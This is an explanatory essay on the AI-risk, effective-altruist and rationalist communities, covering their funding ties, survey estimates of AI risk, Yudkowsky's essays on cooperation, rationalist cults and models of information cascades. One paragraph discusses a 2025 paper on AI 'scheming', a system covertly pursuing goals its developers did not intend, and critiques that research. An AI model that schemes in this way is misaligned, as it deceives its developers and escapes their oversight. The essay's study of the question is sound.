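# Criticism and cooperation among AI-risk, effective-altruist and rationalist communities

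## The communities and what divides them

Most people who work on preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI come from a few overlapping communities. The rationalist community consists of the people and groups around the website LessWrong, who try to improve their reasoning and who worried about AI early. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, and AI risk has become one of its main causes. The AI-risk community consists of those who work mainly on preventing such a catastrophe, whether or not they identify with the other two. They usually worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, though many also worry about people using AI to seize power.

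Members of these communities share funders and employers, and sometimes live together. They disagree about how large the danger from AI is and about nearly every possible response to it, and they tend to do so in public and at length.

### Where each community began

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction helped draw them into the field. For most of its history, MIRI worked on the mathematics of safe AI, but it now campaigns for an international halt to building superintelligence. The forum LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. People post long arguments there, and others criticize them in detail in the comments. Many researchers in AI alignment, the work of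 making AI act according to human values, publish on the site before or instead of submitting to a conference.

Effective altruism took shape at about the same time, among Oxford philosophers and American donors who wanted charity to go where it would do the most measurable good. It started with malaria nets and deworming pills. Part of the movement then adopted longtermism, the view that our effect on the far future matters most morally, and its ranking of causes changed. The philosopher Brian Berkey, an early effective altruist, told 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, that to a longtermist, global poverty can look like "a rounding error" beside human extinction. Berkey and other early members found themselves far from the movement's mainstream. Much of the argument about that change took place on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

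The AI-risk community drew its first members from the effective-altruist (EA) and rationalist communities, along with a few established academics such as Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. It is now much wider, and some members work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Of these companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to EA. Senior staff left OpenAI to start it in 2021 after disagreements over safety, and Mint described it in November 2023 as friendly to effective altruists. PauseAI, whose strategy is far from Anthropic's, is a protest movement that wants governments to stop the development of the most powerful systems. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer article on the gap between AI-safety insiders and the public, mentions Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, as a speaker at a protest called Stop the AI Race.

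The communities differ in manners as well as aims, though there are plenty of exceptions to any generalisation. Rationalists admire people who say unwelcome things and show their reasoning, and a newcomer may find their comments brutal. Effective altruists have built more institutions, such as grant-makers, conferences and career advisers, so they have more reputation to protect. People who work full time on AI risk often have to persuade ministers or machine-learning professors who have never heard of LessWrong, so they write for outsiders.

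### How they overlap

The best-known funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Since January 2024 it has put more than $205 million into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, an AI news outlet that discloses Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

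Staff often move between organisations in these communities. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, came from frontier AI companies. METR has also hired from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice organisation. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at a US government AI centre. Some people also have family ties across organisations. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, notes that Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. The people Transformer interviewed mostly thought that colleagues handled such ties in good faith, but Transformer worries that a group this closely knit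 can mistake its own consensus for truth.

Membership overlaps too, but less than outsiders often assume. Of 265 LessWrong users who answered a question about it in the winter of 2024–25, 26% considered themselves effective altruists, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no. Texas Public Radio lists Yudkowsky among the well-known effective altruists, although he is a founder of the rationalist community and a frequent critic of EA. The station also distinguishes effective altruists, who fund safety work, from "safetyists", who do research and campaigning. Many people do both, and many researchers would reject either label.

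LessWrong opened in 2009, the same year Oxford philosophers launched the giving pledge that grew into EA. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AI risk to a wide readership in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major EA donor, collapsed in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 PauseAI held its first protests, and OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive. Open Philanthropy changed its name in 2025. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic, and other departures followed. The argument over whether safety-minded people should work at such companies was still going on in December.

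### What surveys and studies have found

None of the communities keeps a membership list, so estimates of their size depend on who answers surveys. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports the largest count, 5,975 responses from readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read, though reading a blog is a weak form of membership. Far fewer people, roughly 1,100, worked full time on AI safety in 2025, counting both technical research and policy, up from about 400 in 2022.

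Effective altruists remain divided over how much AI should matter. In a 2024 survey of around 1,850 of them, about 70% placed AI risk at or near the top of their priorities, and about 70% placed global health and poverty there. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, also from 2024, reports that its respondents, all active in the movement, thought AI risk a less promising cause than global health and had lukewarm views on longtermism. Part of the difference may come from the word "promising". A critic observed in the comments that people may call a small cause promising because it has room to grow, while still ranking an established one above it. The same surveys found that effective altruists misjudged one another's views, underestimating how much their community values a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate.

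The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is the most recent evidence of leaders' views. It polled people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or higher. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2033 AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

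AI researchers in general are much less worried. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* cites the usual comparison, a survey of 2,778 published researchers that Grace and colleagues conducted in autumn 2023. The median respondent gave about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the summit question also counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. One summit respondent put extinction itself below 10% but considered disempowerment a serious possibility. Selection must explain much of the remaining gap, since people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of working on it, let alone lead organisations devoted to it.

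People also disputed who counts as a leader. One commenter on the survey complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for agreement with one cluster of ideas, asked them to read memos from that cluster, polled them, and presented the result as what the field's leaders think. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, that many people had probably answered before reading them, and that the results showed a wide range of views anyway. Another commenter listed clusters that the summit might have left out or underrepresented: MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a loose group interested in the social and political side of safety. This commenter wanted to know whether the sharpest critic from each had attended. That seems a better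 test than counting attendees, since a survey can include ten members of a faction and still miss its best argument.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied the communities from outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which covers web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. People can share a method and still reach different results, as the leaders do with estimates that run from 5% to 95%. Someone at 5% and someone at 95% will both state a probability, defend it in a forum post and expect a reply in kind. An outsider who finds the whole exercise spurious will have trouble joining in.

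Co-authorship patterns show a divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased hiring software. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into the two fields. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, a higher share than when they randomly shuffled the labels. Only 5% of papers supplied over 85% of the connections between the fields. The divide is less sharp than the 83% figure suggests, since just over half of the researchers with two or more papers had work that matched both sets of keywords. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where a large part of the AI-risk community publishes.

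### Four kinds of disagreement

Quarrels in these communities go badly when the people in them are arguing about different things. It helps to keep four kinds apart.

Some disagreements are about facts, mainly how likely a catastrophe is (the summit's estimates ranged from 5% to 95%) and how soon it might come. Others are about strategy. Anthropic builds frontier models because it believes careful developers should be among the leaders, while PauseAI wants everyone to stop. The physicist Max Tegmark divides the field roughly this way, into a race-safely camp and a don't-race camp. There are also disagreements about conduct, meaning whether a particular person or organisation is honest or competent. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid"; more than 700 of about 770 employees called for his return, and he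 was back within a week. Other disagreements are about norms, meaning how people ought to argue and what they owe one another when they do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes turning the habit of sharing ideas on forums into formal duties to publish research materials and disclose the results of red teaming, the deliberate search for flaws in one's own work.

These kinds of disagreement overlap. In the summit survey, people who expected AI to automate most work by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, while people who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. Their disagreement about strategy was partly about timing, and better forecasts might shrink it, though they wouldn't settle a dispute over whether someone lied.

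A single sentence can also contain two kinds of criticism. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model) "misguided". He attributed the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and of associated grant-makers. Researchers who favour the method can answer the first criticism with results, but experiments can't answer the implication that they follow power and money.

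### Internal criticism and its neighbours

Internal criticism is criticism of a community's ideas, organisations or members by people who share its main aims. A member of PauseAI who accuses Anthropic of recklessness is an internal critic in this sense, because both want to avoid a catastrophe from AI. The definition depends on aims, so it applies even when critics have never met the people they criticise and have no wish to meet them.

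Outside attack comes from people who reject those aims. A clear case is the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the US Defense Department posted after Coxon's resignation. Many AI ethicists are a different sort of outside critic. They want to reduce harm from AI, but they think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Outside critics can be right, and a community that listens only to its internal critics will miss whatever all its members take for granted. Ahmed told Mint that urgent fear of extinction "clouds their ability to take in critique from outside the culture".

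Whistleblowing differs from internal criticism because a whistleblower discloses information about wrongdoing that an organisation has hidden, while an internal critic can work entirely from public material. A whistleblower also need not share the organisation's aims. Ordinary scientific dispute differs from both because it concerns whether the evidence supports a claim, and the answer does not depend on what either side hopes to achieve.

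A 2025 paper on AI "scheming", quoted by Transformer, combines a scientific dispute about weak evidence with criticism of a community. Scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. The paper compares research on it to attempts some fifty years ago to teach language to apes, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. It also says that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers on scheming, that its members already believe in the danger, and that groupthink is a constant risk. Because the paper's authors take the risks seriously, this is also internal criticism, although some of the researchers it describes might have taken it for an attack.

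Cooperation here means funding, staffing or carrying out something together. The people involved need not agree, even about whether it will work. Coefficient Giving, for example, is the main funder of Transformer, which published a long article arguing that the network of groups Coefficient Giving supports is too insular.

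## Why independent thinkers struggle to act together

Members of the rationalist community have long complained that they are bad at funding or working on projects when they don't share all the leaders' opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known explanation in March 2009, soon after LessWrong opened. It is part of "The Craft and the Community", a series of essays about how people who care about clear thinking might achieve things as a group. *Rationality Reading Group*, a set of notes from 2016, summarises all 22 essays.

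### Silent donors

Yudkowsky opens *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* with two appeals for money. In the synagogue he had to attend when he was young, the rabbi and the treasurer explained the year's expenses, and members called out their pledges from their seats. Years later, he wrote an appeal for what is now MIRI and sent it to mailing lists full of programmers, atheists, libertarians and science-fiction fans. Almost immediately, people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the institute's mission, and others suggested better sources of money but didn't offer to approach them. Donations were also arriving, some with warm notes, but no donor told the lists, so someone who had just given money would come back the next day and find only arguments against donating.

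Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but each thinks the others reject it, because few say it aloud. In Yudkowsky's example, a cult leader speaks, the doubters keep quiet, and each doubter takes the others' silence for belief. People who still can't believe eventually leave, so those who remain agree more and hear fewer objections, a process he calls evaporative cooling. On the mailing lists, he saw supporters keep quiet instead, so each of them could take the objections for the general opinion.

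Yudkowsky blames a culture of objections for independent thinkers' difficulty in acting together. At a conference, nobody minds if the first three people at the microphone attack the speaker's graphs, but this audience would flee if all three said that they agreed with everything and thought the speaker brilliant. People there show their intelligence by finding flaws, so agreement looks weak. Yudkowsky thinks that tolerating only disagreement is as irrational as tolerating only agreement, since both shut out some honest thoughts. He calls someone who tolerates only disagreement "half a rationalist", and he would train people to agree as well as disagree, even having them wear uniforms and applaud.

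Yudkowsky's other explanation is embarrassment about strong feeling. Many people in this crowd imagine a rational person as unemotional, like Spock, or as a cynic who shows superior judgement by caring less than everyone else. They would be uncomfortable if a speaker offered to die for the fight against aging. But nothing in probability theory or decision theory forbids caring, and Yudkowsky thinks people should feel whatever the facts warrant. He accepts that a taboo on emotional language may help scientific papers, but he wants people to use such language when something needs to be done.

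Some readers recognised the habit in themselves, including a commenter on *Why Our Kind Can’t Cooperate* who described going into "Vulcan mode" on LessWrong and cutting out thanks and agreement for fear that others would take them for noise. Commenters also gave more ordinary explanations for the donors' silence. One was that American custom, influenced by Christianity, discourages people from announcing their gifts. Another was that people tend to post when they have something to add, which is more often a disagreement. If this second explanation is the main one, an upvote button, which LessWrong had, fixes much of the problem.

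Yudkowsky doesn't say how many people on the lists gave, how many refused, or whether the objections cost MIRI any money. If most people on the lists weren't privately in favour of giving, there was no pluralistic ignorance, only a minority of donors who kept quiet. The comparison with the synagogue is also loose, because its members knew one another and were paying for something they used themselves, while MIRI was asking scattered readers of mailing lists to fund work for the benefit of humanity. In a later essay in the series, Yudkowsky himself wondered how much of religion's advantage comes from people meeting in person.

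Yudkowsky also mentions an acquaintance with a rationalist cause who keeps asking why a flying-saucer religion, the Raëlians, can attract tens of thousands of members when the cause can't attract a thousand. He takes the question seriously but also gives the best answer to it, which is that there may be a hundred failed saucer cults for every famous one. Free software also complicates his argument, because many of the same argumentative programmers have built large systems together, helped by a rule that anyone who dislikes a project's direction may copy the code and start a rival version.

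He argues from principle that more knowledge should never leave you worse off, because you can always do what you would have done in ignorance. An army whose privates all understand strategy should therefore beat one whose privates just follow orders. This reasoning is right for one person deciding alone, but it can fail for a group because people respond to what others know. If a village learned in advance whose houses would burn down, the lucky ones would stop paying into the common insurance fund. Well-informed people can therefore coordinate badly even if none of them is half a rationalist, and a better attitude to agreement may not be enough. One critic of the essay suggested an assurance contract, in which each person promises to contribute only if enough others do.

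Surveys offer firmer evidence that members of these communities misread one another. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the views of about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers with their predictions of their communities' views. The effective altruists expected more enthusiasm for longtermist causes than respondents reported. The alignment researchers mostly thought that work on AI capabilities and work on AI safety were compatible, but expected their colleagues to disagree. This is close to pluralistic ignorance, although the respondents may differ from the wider community whose views they were predicting.

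### What happened when donors spoke up

In December 2010 the institute, then called the Singularity Institute, ran another appeal, and two wealthy supporters promised to match gifts up to a total of $125,000. A former visiting fellow posted it on LessWrong as *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. This time dozens of donors announced their gifts in the comments, including $100 from a "poor college student" and a cheque for $13,200, and readers praised them. One donor noticed that when the official total was $8,500, the gifts announced in the thread came to about $6,700, so most of the early money seems to have come from people who announced their gifts. Less than two years after Yudkowsky's essay, people from much the same crowd as the silent donors were giving openly, though the matching offer may have helped.

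Announcing gifts had a drawback that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention. The first donor in the thread gave $2,700, the entire balance of a bank account. Other users then argued at length about whether this was sensible for someone with no other savings. The donor had stocks, a secure job and family to fall back on, but a reader who copied the gift might not. Another user joked that the institute had found a way to sell karma, the points that LessWrong users award one another. Social encouragement gets people to give to bad causes about as well as to good ones.

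The old habit persisted in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *this is a review of the reviews*, one user complained that reviewers who shared the book's alarm had focused on quibbles about its analogies and length. One reviewer admitted thinking the book "entirely correct" and criticising only its presentation, and regretted not saying so at the top. Another critic had been recommending the book to acquaintances. Like the donors, both had kept their support out of public view. But one of the book's authors, who also joined the discussion, did not want anyone pressured to hide a disagreement.

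That is close to Yudkowsky's fallback position in 2009. He preferred that objectors choose another time to speak, as they did at the synagogue, but failing that he asked people to voice both support and objections in public. The fallback is much easier to defend. As a commenter pointed out, there is always a fundraiser going on, so a rule against criticism during fundraisers would soon rule out criticism altogether. Another commenter wanted people who agree to say why. Someone who agrees from experience adds new evidence, while someone who agrees out of trust in Yudkowsky should say so, so that nobody counts Yudkowsky's evidence twice. Such double counting can start an information cascade, in which people copy earlier opinions and mistake the copies for independent support.

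### The price for joining

People may praise a project and still refuse to join it. In *Your Price for Joining*, from later the same month, Yudkowsky compares them to players of the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept a penny, but then the first would have no reason to offer more. In experiments, most proposers offer half, and most responders reject anything under 20%. In Indonesia, where average income was then $670 a year, some players turned down $30 out of $100.

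Suppose that a charity helps mugging victims and keeps its funds in a money-market account, where they earn less than they could. You would do more good by joining than by fighting crime alone, but if you join too readily, the charity has no reason to invest better, so you refuse to join until it does. Yudkowsky thinks that people in his circle demand far too much before they join a group.

If each of *n* members insists on a share *s* of the pot, the group can satisfy them all only if *n* × *s* is at most 1. Two members who each insist on 20% can strike a deal, and so can five. Fifty members who each insist on 20% are asking for 50 × 0.2 = 10 times the pot. A group of 50 can satisfy everyone only if the average demand is at most 2%.

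Yudkowsky thinks people demand too much before joining a group because their instincts evolved in bands of about 40 people, where one person's objections could reasonably change the plan. A newcomer to an organisation of 1,000 talks to one representative, feels like an equal, and never sees the hundred negotiations that came before. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence. A commenter thought the same instincts might make people underestimate what a large organisation can do for them, which would also keep them out, but not because they demand too much.

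Yudkowsky's arithmetic also assumes that the members' demands compete. Demands for shares of a pot do compete, but if all fifty members want the charity to move its money into a better fund, one decision satisfies everybody and leaves the charity richer. The arithmetic applies best to fifty people who each want a different strategy, or to his own example of the sender of the 451st email, who refuses to help until the website has a sans-serif font.

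His rule for such cases is that people shouldn't withhold help because of an annoying flaw if joining would do good on balance and they wouldn't put in the hours or years needed to fix it. If the flaw matters that much to them, they should join and fix it. He makes exceptions for bad faith and for projects that won't let a competent person make a repair that harms nobody else. In the second case, he thinks "a little blackmail" may be in order from someone with enough to offer.

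Leaders who can count on support may see no need to listen. Yudkowsky concedes that his rule may be "a little extreme" and that unconditional support would create problems of its own. His remedy, fixing things from inside, suits a programmer who can rewrite the code, provided the maintainers accept the changes. It is much less suitable for someone who gives $50 a year, because they can't spend years reforming an institute's strategy and the $50 is their only leverage. Flaws are often easier to notice than to repair, and a person who notices one without repairing it may still be right. When Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the same institute in 2012, he was judging it on behalf of donors and was not offering to run it.

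Other commenters thought that refusing to join a group was often reasonable, because groups drift or get hijacked, and one that differs slightly from your views today may differ greatly in five years. One reply was that a group may also drift towards your views if you help to steer it. Another was that drift would matter less if people found it easier to leave groups they would no longer join. The second reply seems better, since it protects members who have no influence.

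Joining also exposes people to ridicule for anything the organisation does, which they can avoid by staying out. And many had found something better to do. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility in a parenthesis but sets it aside, saying that people seldom think that way. One commenter suspected that having other things to do explained most of the carping, because people who feel guilty about neglecting a good cause persuade themselves that it is a bad one.

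Yudkowsky wanted people to join groups more readily, and he led an organisation that wanted members and money. He acknowledged this, describing himself as "someone who goes around trying to herd cats" and admitting that he may be prejudiced. A commenter added that the rule applies equally to founders, who could join another imperfect project instead of starting their own. Another complained that 19 of the 22 links in the essay on cooperation led to Yudkowsky's own writing, and that calls for cooperation too often mean "get behind my ideas and my agenda". He answered that he linked to himself because he knew what he had written. His interest in the outcome is a reason to want more evidence than one fundraising appeal and some hypothetical examples about conferences and armies, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

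### Punishing people for being too kind

Yudkowsky's *Tolerate Tolerance* is about people who are good at spotting bad reasoning and get annoyed with friends who forgive it. His example is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had something nice to say about everyone, including a notorious crank who put the compliment in his email signature. Yudkowsky was tempted to think less of Goertzel for this. But that would have required Goertzel to dislike everyone Yudkowsky disliked before the two could work together, and no large group can meet that standard because different things annoy different people.

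Cooperation usually requires punishing people who cheat. If a group also punishes those who fail to punish, it can sustain almost any rule, even one that hurts all its members. Suppose denouncing a colleague harms you a little, but keeping quiet harms you more because the others will then denounce you. Everyone then denounces the colleague, whether or not the colleague deserves it, and nobody gains by being the first to stop. This looks like strong agreement to outsiders, and the members may see it that way too.

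This seems the soundest of the 2009 arguments, because it rests on a familiar result in game theory and hardly at all on anecdote. But it has a limit that Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. Being nice about a crank's theory does other people very little harm, but vouching for someone who mistreats colleagues can harm those colleagues a great deal, and they have good reason to be a little less trusting of whoever vouched.

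### Groups that held together too well

Some groups on the edges of the rationalist community have failed in the opposite way. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an article in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected to such groups. The groups included Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; Leverage Research, an organisation that studied psychology; and the Zizians, a loose group that Brennan describes as linked to six violent deaths. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and clients. These ties got the interviewees to talk, but they also make the article an insider's account. Brennan thinks the wider community works well, and counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some of these groups seem to have done no real harm.

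Yudkowsky had ascribed several of the mechanisms to cults. According to Brennan, when a follower in Black Lotus objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would discuss it with several others. If three thought he was in the wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to speak to the objector, who never learned that most people shared the objection. Former members of Leverage told Brennan that nobody planned the isolation there. Researchers lived together to save money, dated one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and mail. Teams kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't check on the rest. Interviewees said that no single person was to blame, and that some teams stayed normal to the end.

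One subculture has produced both people who can't agree to fund a charity and people who, like some at Leverage, came to share beliefs about demons. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts often look for someone else to trust: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." The same distrust would lead one person to post objections on a mailing list and another to move in with a guru. Most interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves, and not only group pressure, did much of the damage. Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to a version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened, but calls any account of that group speculative because it has no former members to interview.

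Brennan's evidence also counts against part of Yudkowsky's remedy. Yudkowsky wanted people to feel the full importance of a cause, but people in the failed groups felt it so strongly that a quarrel about washing up could seem to affect the fate of humanity. Yet the same feeling helped Mike Blume, who was depressed and unemployed when he arrived at Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got out of bed each morning because he thought the future depended on it, and he learned to program. The house gave its members ordinary things to do, such as learning to drive and finding jobs. Similarly, a team at Leverage that worked on a cryptocurrency fared better than teams that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds.

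Outsiders can make such a group worse. Members of organisations that other rationalists disliked found they had to defend their employer at every party, so they went to fewer parties and heard fewer outside opinions. Yudkowsky warned of this effect in *Tolerate Tolerance*, and Brennan's advice is much like his, to stay friends with members and not make them answer for the group. One interviewee doubted that rationalists are more dysfunctional than anyone else and called them only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Ten interviews with no comparison group can't settle that, but they do show that a culture of raising objections gives little protection to people who have moved somewhere they no longer hear them.

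### A home and a workplace

Sarah Constantin had proposed a different remedy in *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017). The rationalists of Berkeley had built a good place to live, with shared houses, help for members in trouble and a welcome for people who fitted in nowhere else. Constantin liked living there and wanted more of it. But the community was doing badly at projects meant to change the outside world, and Constantin thought the two aims needed opposite rules. A home has to take people in, while a research team must be able to turn them away, expect results from its members, and hire the best person whether or not anyone knows them socially. Constantin observed that successful start-ups founded by rationalists almost never employed only rationalists.

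In 2009, Yudkowsky hoped that rationalists could organise communities around good causes and get the benefits of both a church and a task force. Leverage shows how that can go wrong. According to Brennan, it was reluctant to fire people and instead moved them from team to team, including some whom the work was harming and some who were harming others. Being fired or resigning would have been a catastrophe for a member whose job, home, friends and therapy all came from one organisation.

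Constantin's division would also settle part of the argument about the synagogue. A community that exists for its members can reasonably ask them to contribute and postpone their complaints, but the people running a project with outside goals need to hear when its strategy is wrong, even from those who have given nothing. The drawback of the division is that a small cause may have few recruits beyond its founders' friends, and those friends may work harder, and for less money, than strangers would. Constantin accepted that communities and projects would keep mixing, but wanted people to stop treating a pleasant social life as progress on the mission.

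In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (December 2025), Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, drew a similar line between rallying donors and checking candidates. Political goals need many people to move in lockstep, which rationalists hate, and Raemon thinks they hate it "for good reason". Allies who recommend one another stop passing on bad news about one another. Raemon had once given money to a candidate mainly because the candidate was an effective altruist, and felt uneasy about it. A later gift of $7,000 to Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was easier to defend because Bores had already got an AI safety bill passed. Raemon would therefore have different people do the rallying and the checking, and would keep LessWrong for the checking. The checkers would work as individuals, since colleagues in one organisation feel pressure to protect one another's reputations.

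## When disagreement makes a group more accurate

Loyalty among colleagues is one reason to keep judgements separate. Another is that people who see one another's choices may stop contributing their own evidence. Economists have shown that this can happen even when everyone is honest and nobody feels pressure to conform.

### A crowd that rests on two opinions

In the strict sense, an information cascade occurs when people do best to copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, used their own paper as an example. A referee who learns that one journal has rejected the paper will lean towards rejecting it too, and a third referee who learns of two rejections will lean further.

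Suppose people decide one at a time whether a research programme is worth joining. Each has one piece of private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own piece.

The first person follows their own evidence. The second does too, because evidence that conflicts with the first person's choice produces a tie. If the first two agree, the third person has two pieces of evidence on one side and at most one on the other, and so joins them either way. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third choice, and everyone afterwards copies for the same reason. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

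The first two people are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise they split and the process restarts. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / 0.58, or about 15.5%. A cascade will have begun by the tenth person almost 99% of the time, and after that, adding another thousand people won't make the group more accurate. If 15 people wrote down what their own evidence suggested and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

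How people break ties has a large effect on the group's accuracy. In the 1992 paper, people with tied evidence toss a coin, so the second person sometimes agrees with the first by luck, and the third can't tell when this has happened. Wrong cascades then occur about 25% of the time, which is hardly better than the 30% error rate of someone who ignores everybody else. If the second person instead trusts their own evidence a little too much, they follow it when the evidence is tied. This makes them no less accurate and leaves everyone after them better informed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) discusses this benefit of overconfidence.

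They also show how an expert who is only slightly more accurate than the others can make a group less accurate. If everyone knows that the first person is right 71% of the time, conflicting evidence from the second person no longer produces a tie, so the second person follows the expert, and so does everyone else. The group is then wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as when nobody stood out. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts in the US Navy still do something similar.

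If people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, the group eventually finds the right answer. Letting people give finer answers than yes or no can also help, because someone who moves from 80% to 70% reveals a change that a second "yes" would hide. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, one new piece of public evidence can be enough to break it.

### Deference among people who worry about AI

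Deference means adopting someone else's conclusion because you trust their judgement, without checking the argument. Everyone has to defer sometimes, because nobody has time to check every claim about computer chips, AI training and the politics of treaties. Deferring to someone better informed will usually make your view more accurate, but it is a mistake to count the people who deferred as further evidence for the conclusion.

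The rationalist habit of arguing at length in public should protect against cascades, because readers can see much of the evidence behind a belief. But many of the choices newcomers see, such as a friend taking a job at Anthropic or a respected funder making a grant, show little of the evidence behind them. A student who sees five friends take up interpretability research may not know that four of them were copying the fifth.

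In an EA Forum post after FTX's collapse, a doctoral student in AI safety described how this can happen. Someone writes a blog post that makes a claim feel plausible, and several researchers call the claim worth looking into. Others hear so much talk about it that they start to think it is probably true, and then people begin research that assumes it. The student's example was the claim that a sufficiently advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably kill everyone. The student thought this was false and could find no peer-reviewed defence of it. This is one person's account, but the steps resemble those in the model.

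Shared sources can do the same damage without any queue. Suppose 15 people each adopt the conclusion of one of three essays, five to an essay, and each essay independently has a 70% chance of being right. A majority vote of the 15 then reflects only three independent judgments, and it will be wrong about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for 15 independent judgments of the same accuracy.

Nobody knows how independent the leaders' estimates in the summit survey were. The answers varied too widely for attendees to have all copied one number, but they could still have drawn on the same few arguments. Organisers could learn more by asking each person for two estimates, one based on their own reading of the arguments and one that takes account of colleagues' views. If the first set varied much more than the second, that would suggest heavy deference.

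### Whether researchers can share too much

Sharing evidence corrects a cascade, but *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a group of simulated scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

In one model, doctors have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better and prescribes whichever drug they think is better. After each round, the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

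Doctors get evidence about the new drug only when some of them prescribe it. If they all see the same run of unlucky results, they may all give up on the drug even though it is better, and then there will be no new results to correct them. If they are instead arranged in a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, fewer of them see the unlucky results at once, and a few keep prescribing the drug long enough to get results that bring the others back to it.

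Zollman's new drug worked 50.1% of the time, which is very hard to tell from 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation with easier problems. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage was also small with 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates. When they all talked to one another, they reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds. Talking less therefore helps mainly when researchers are few, their samples are small and the rival theories are hard to tell apart.

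Much of AI safety fits that description. The field is small and spread over many approaches, and an experiment on today's AI systems may reveal little about how a method would work on far more capable ones. But Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say with confidence which real communities resemble the model, and they think there are better remedies than withholding data from people. Some researchers can be stubborn, or keep trying a theory that looks worse, while everyone still sees all the data. Researchers can also require more data before they drop a theory.

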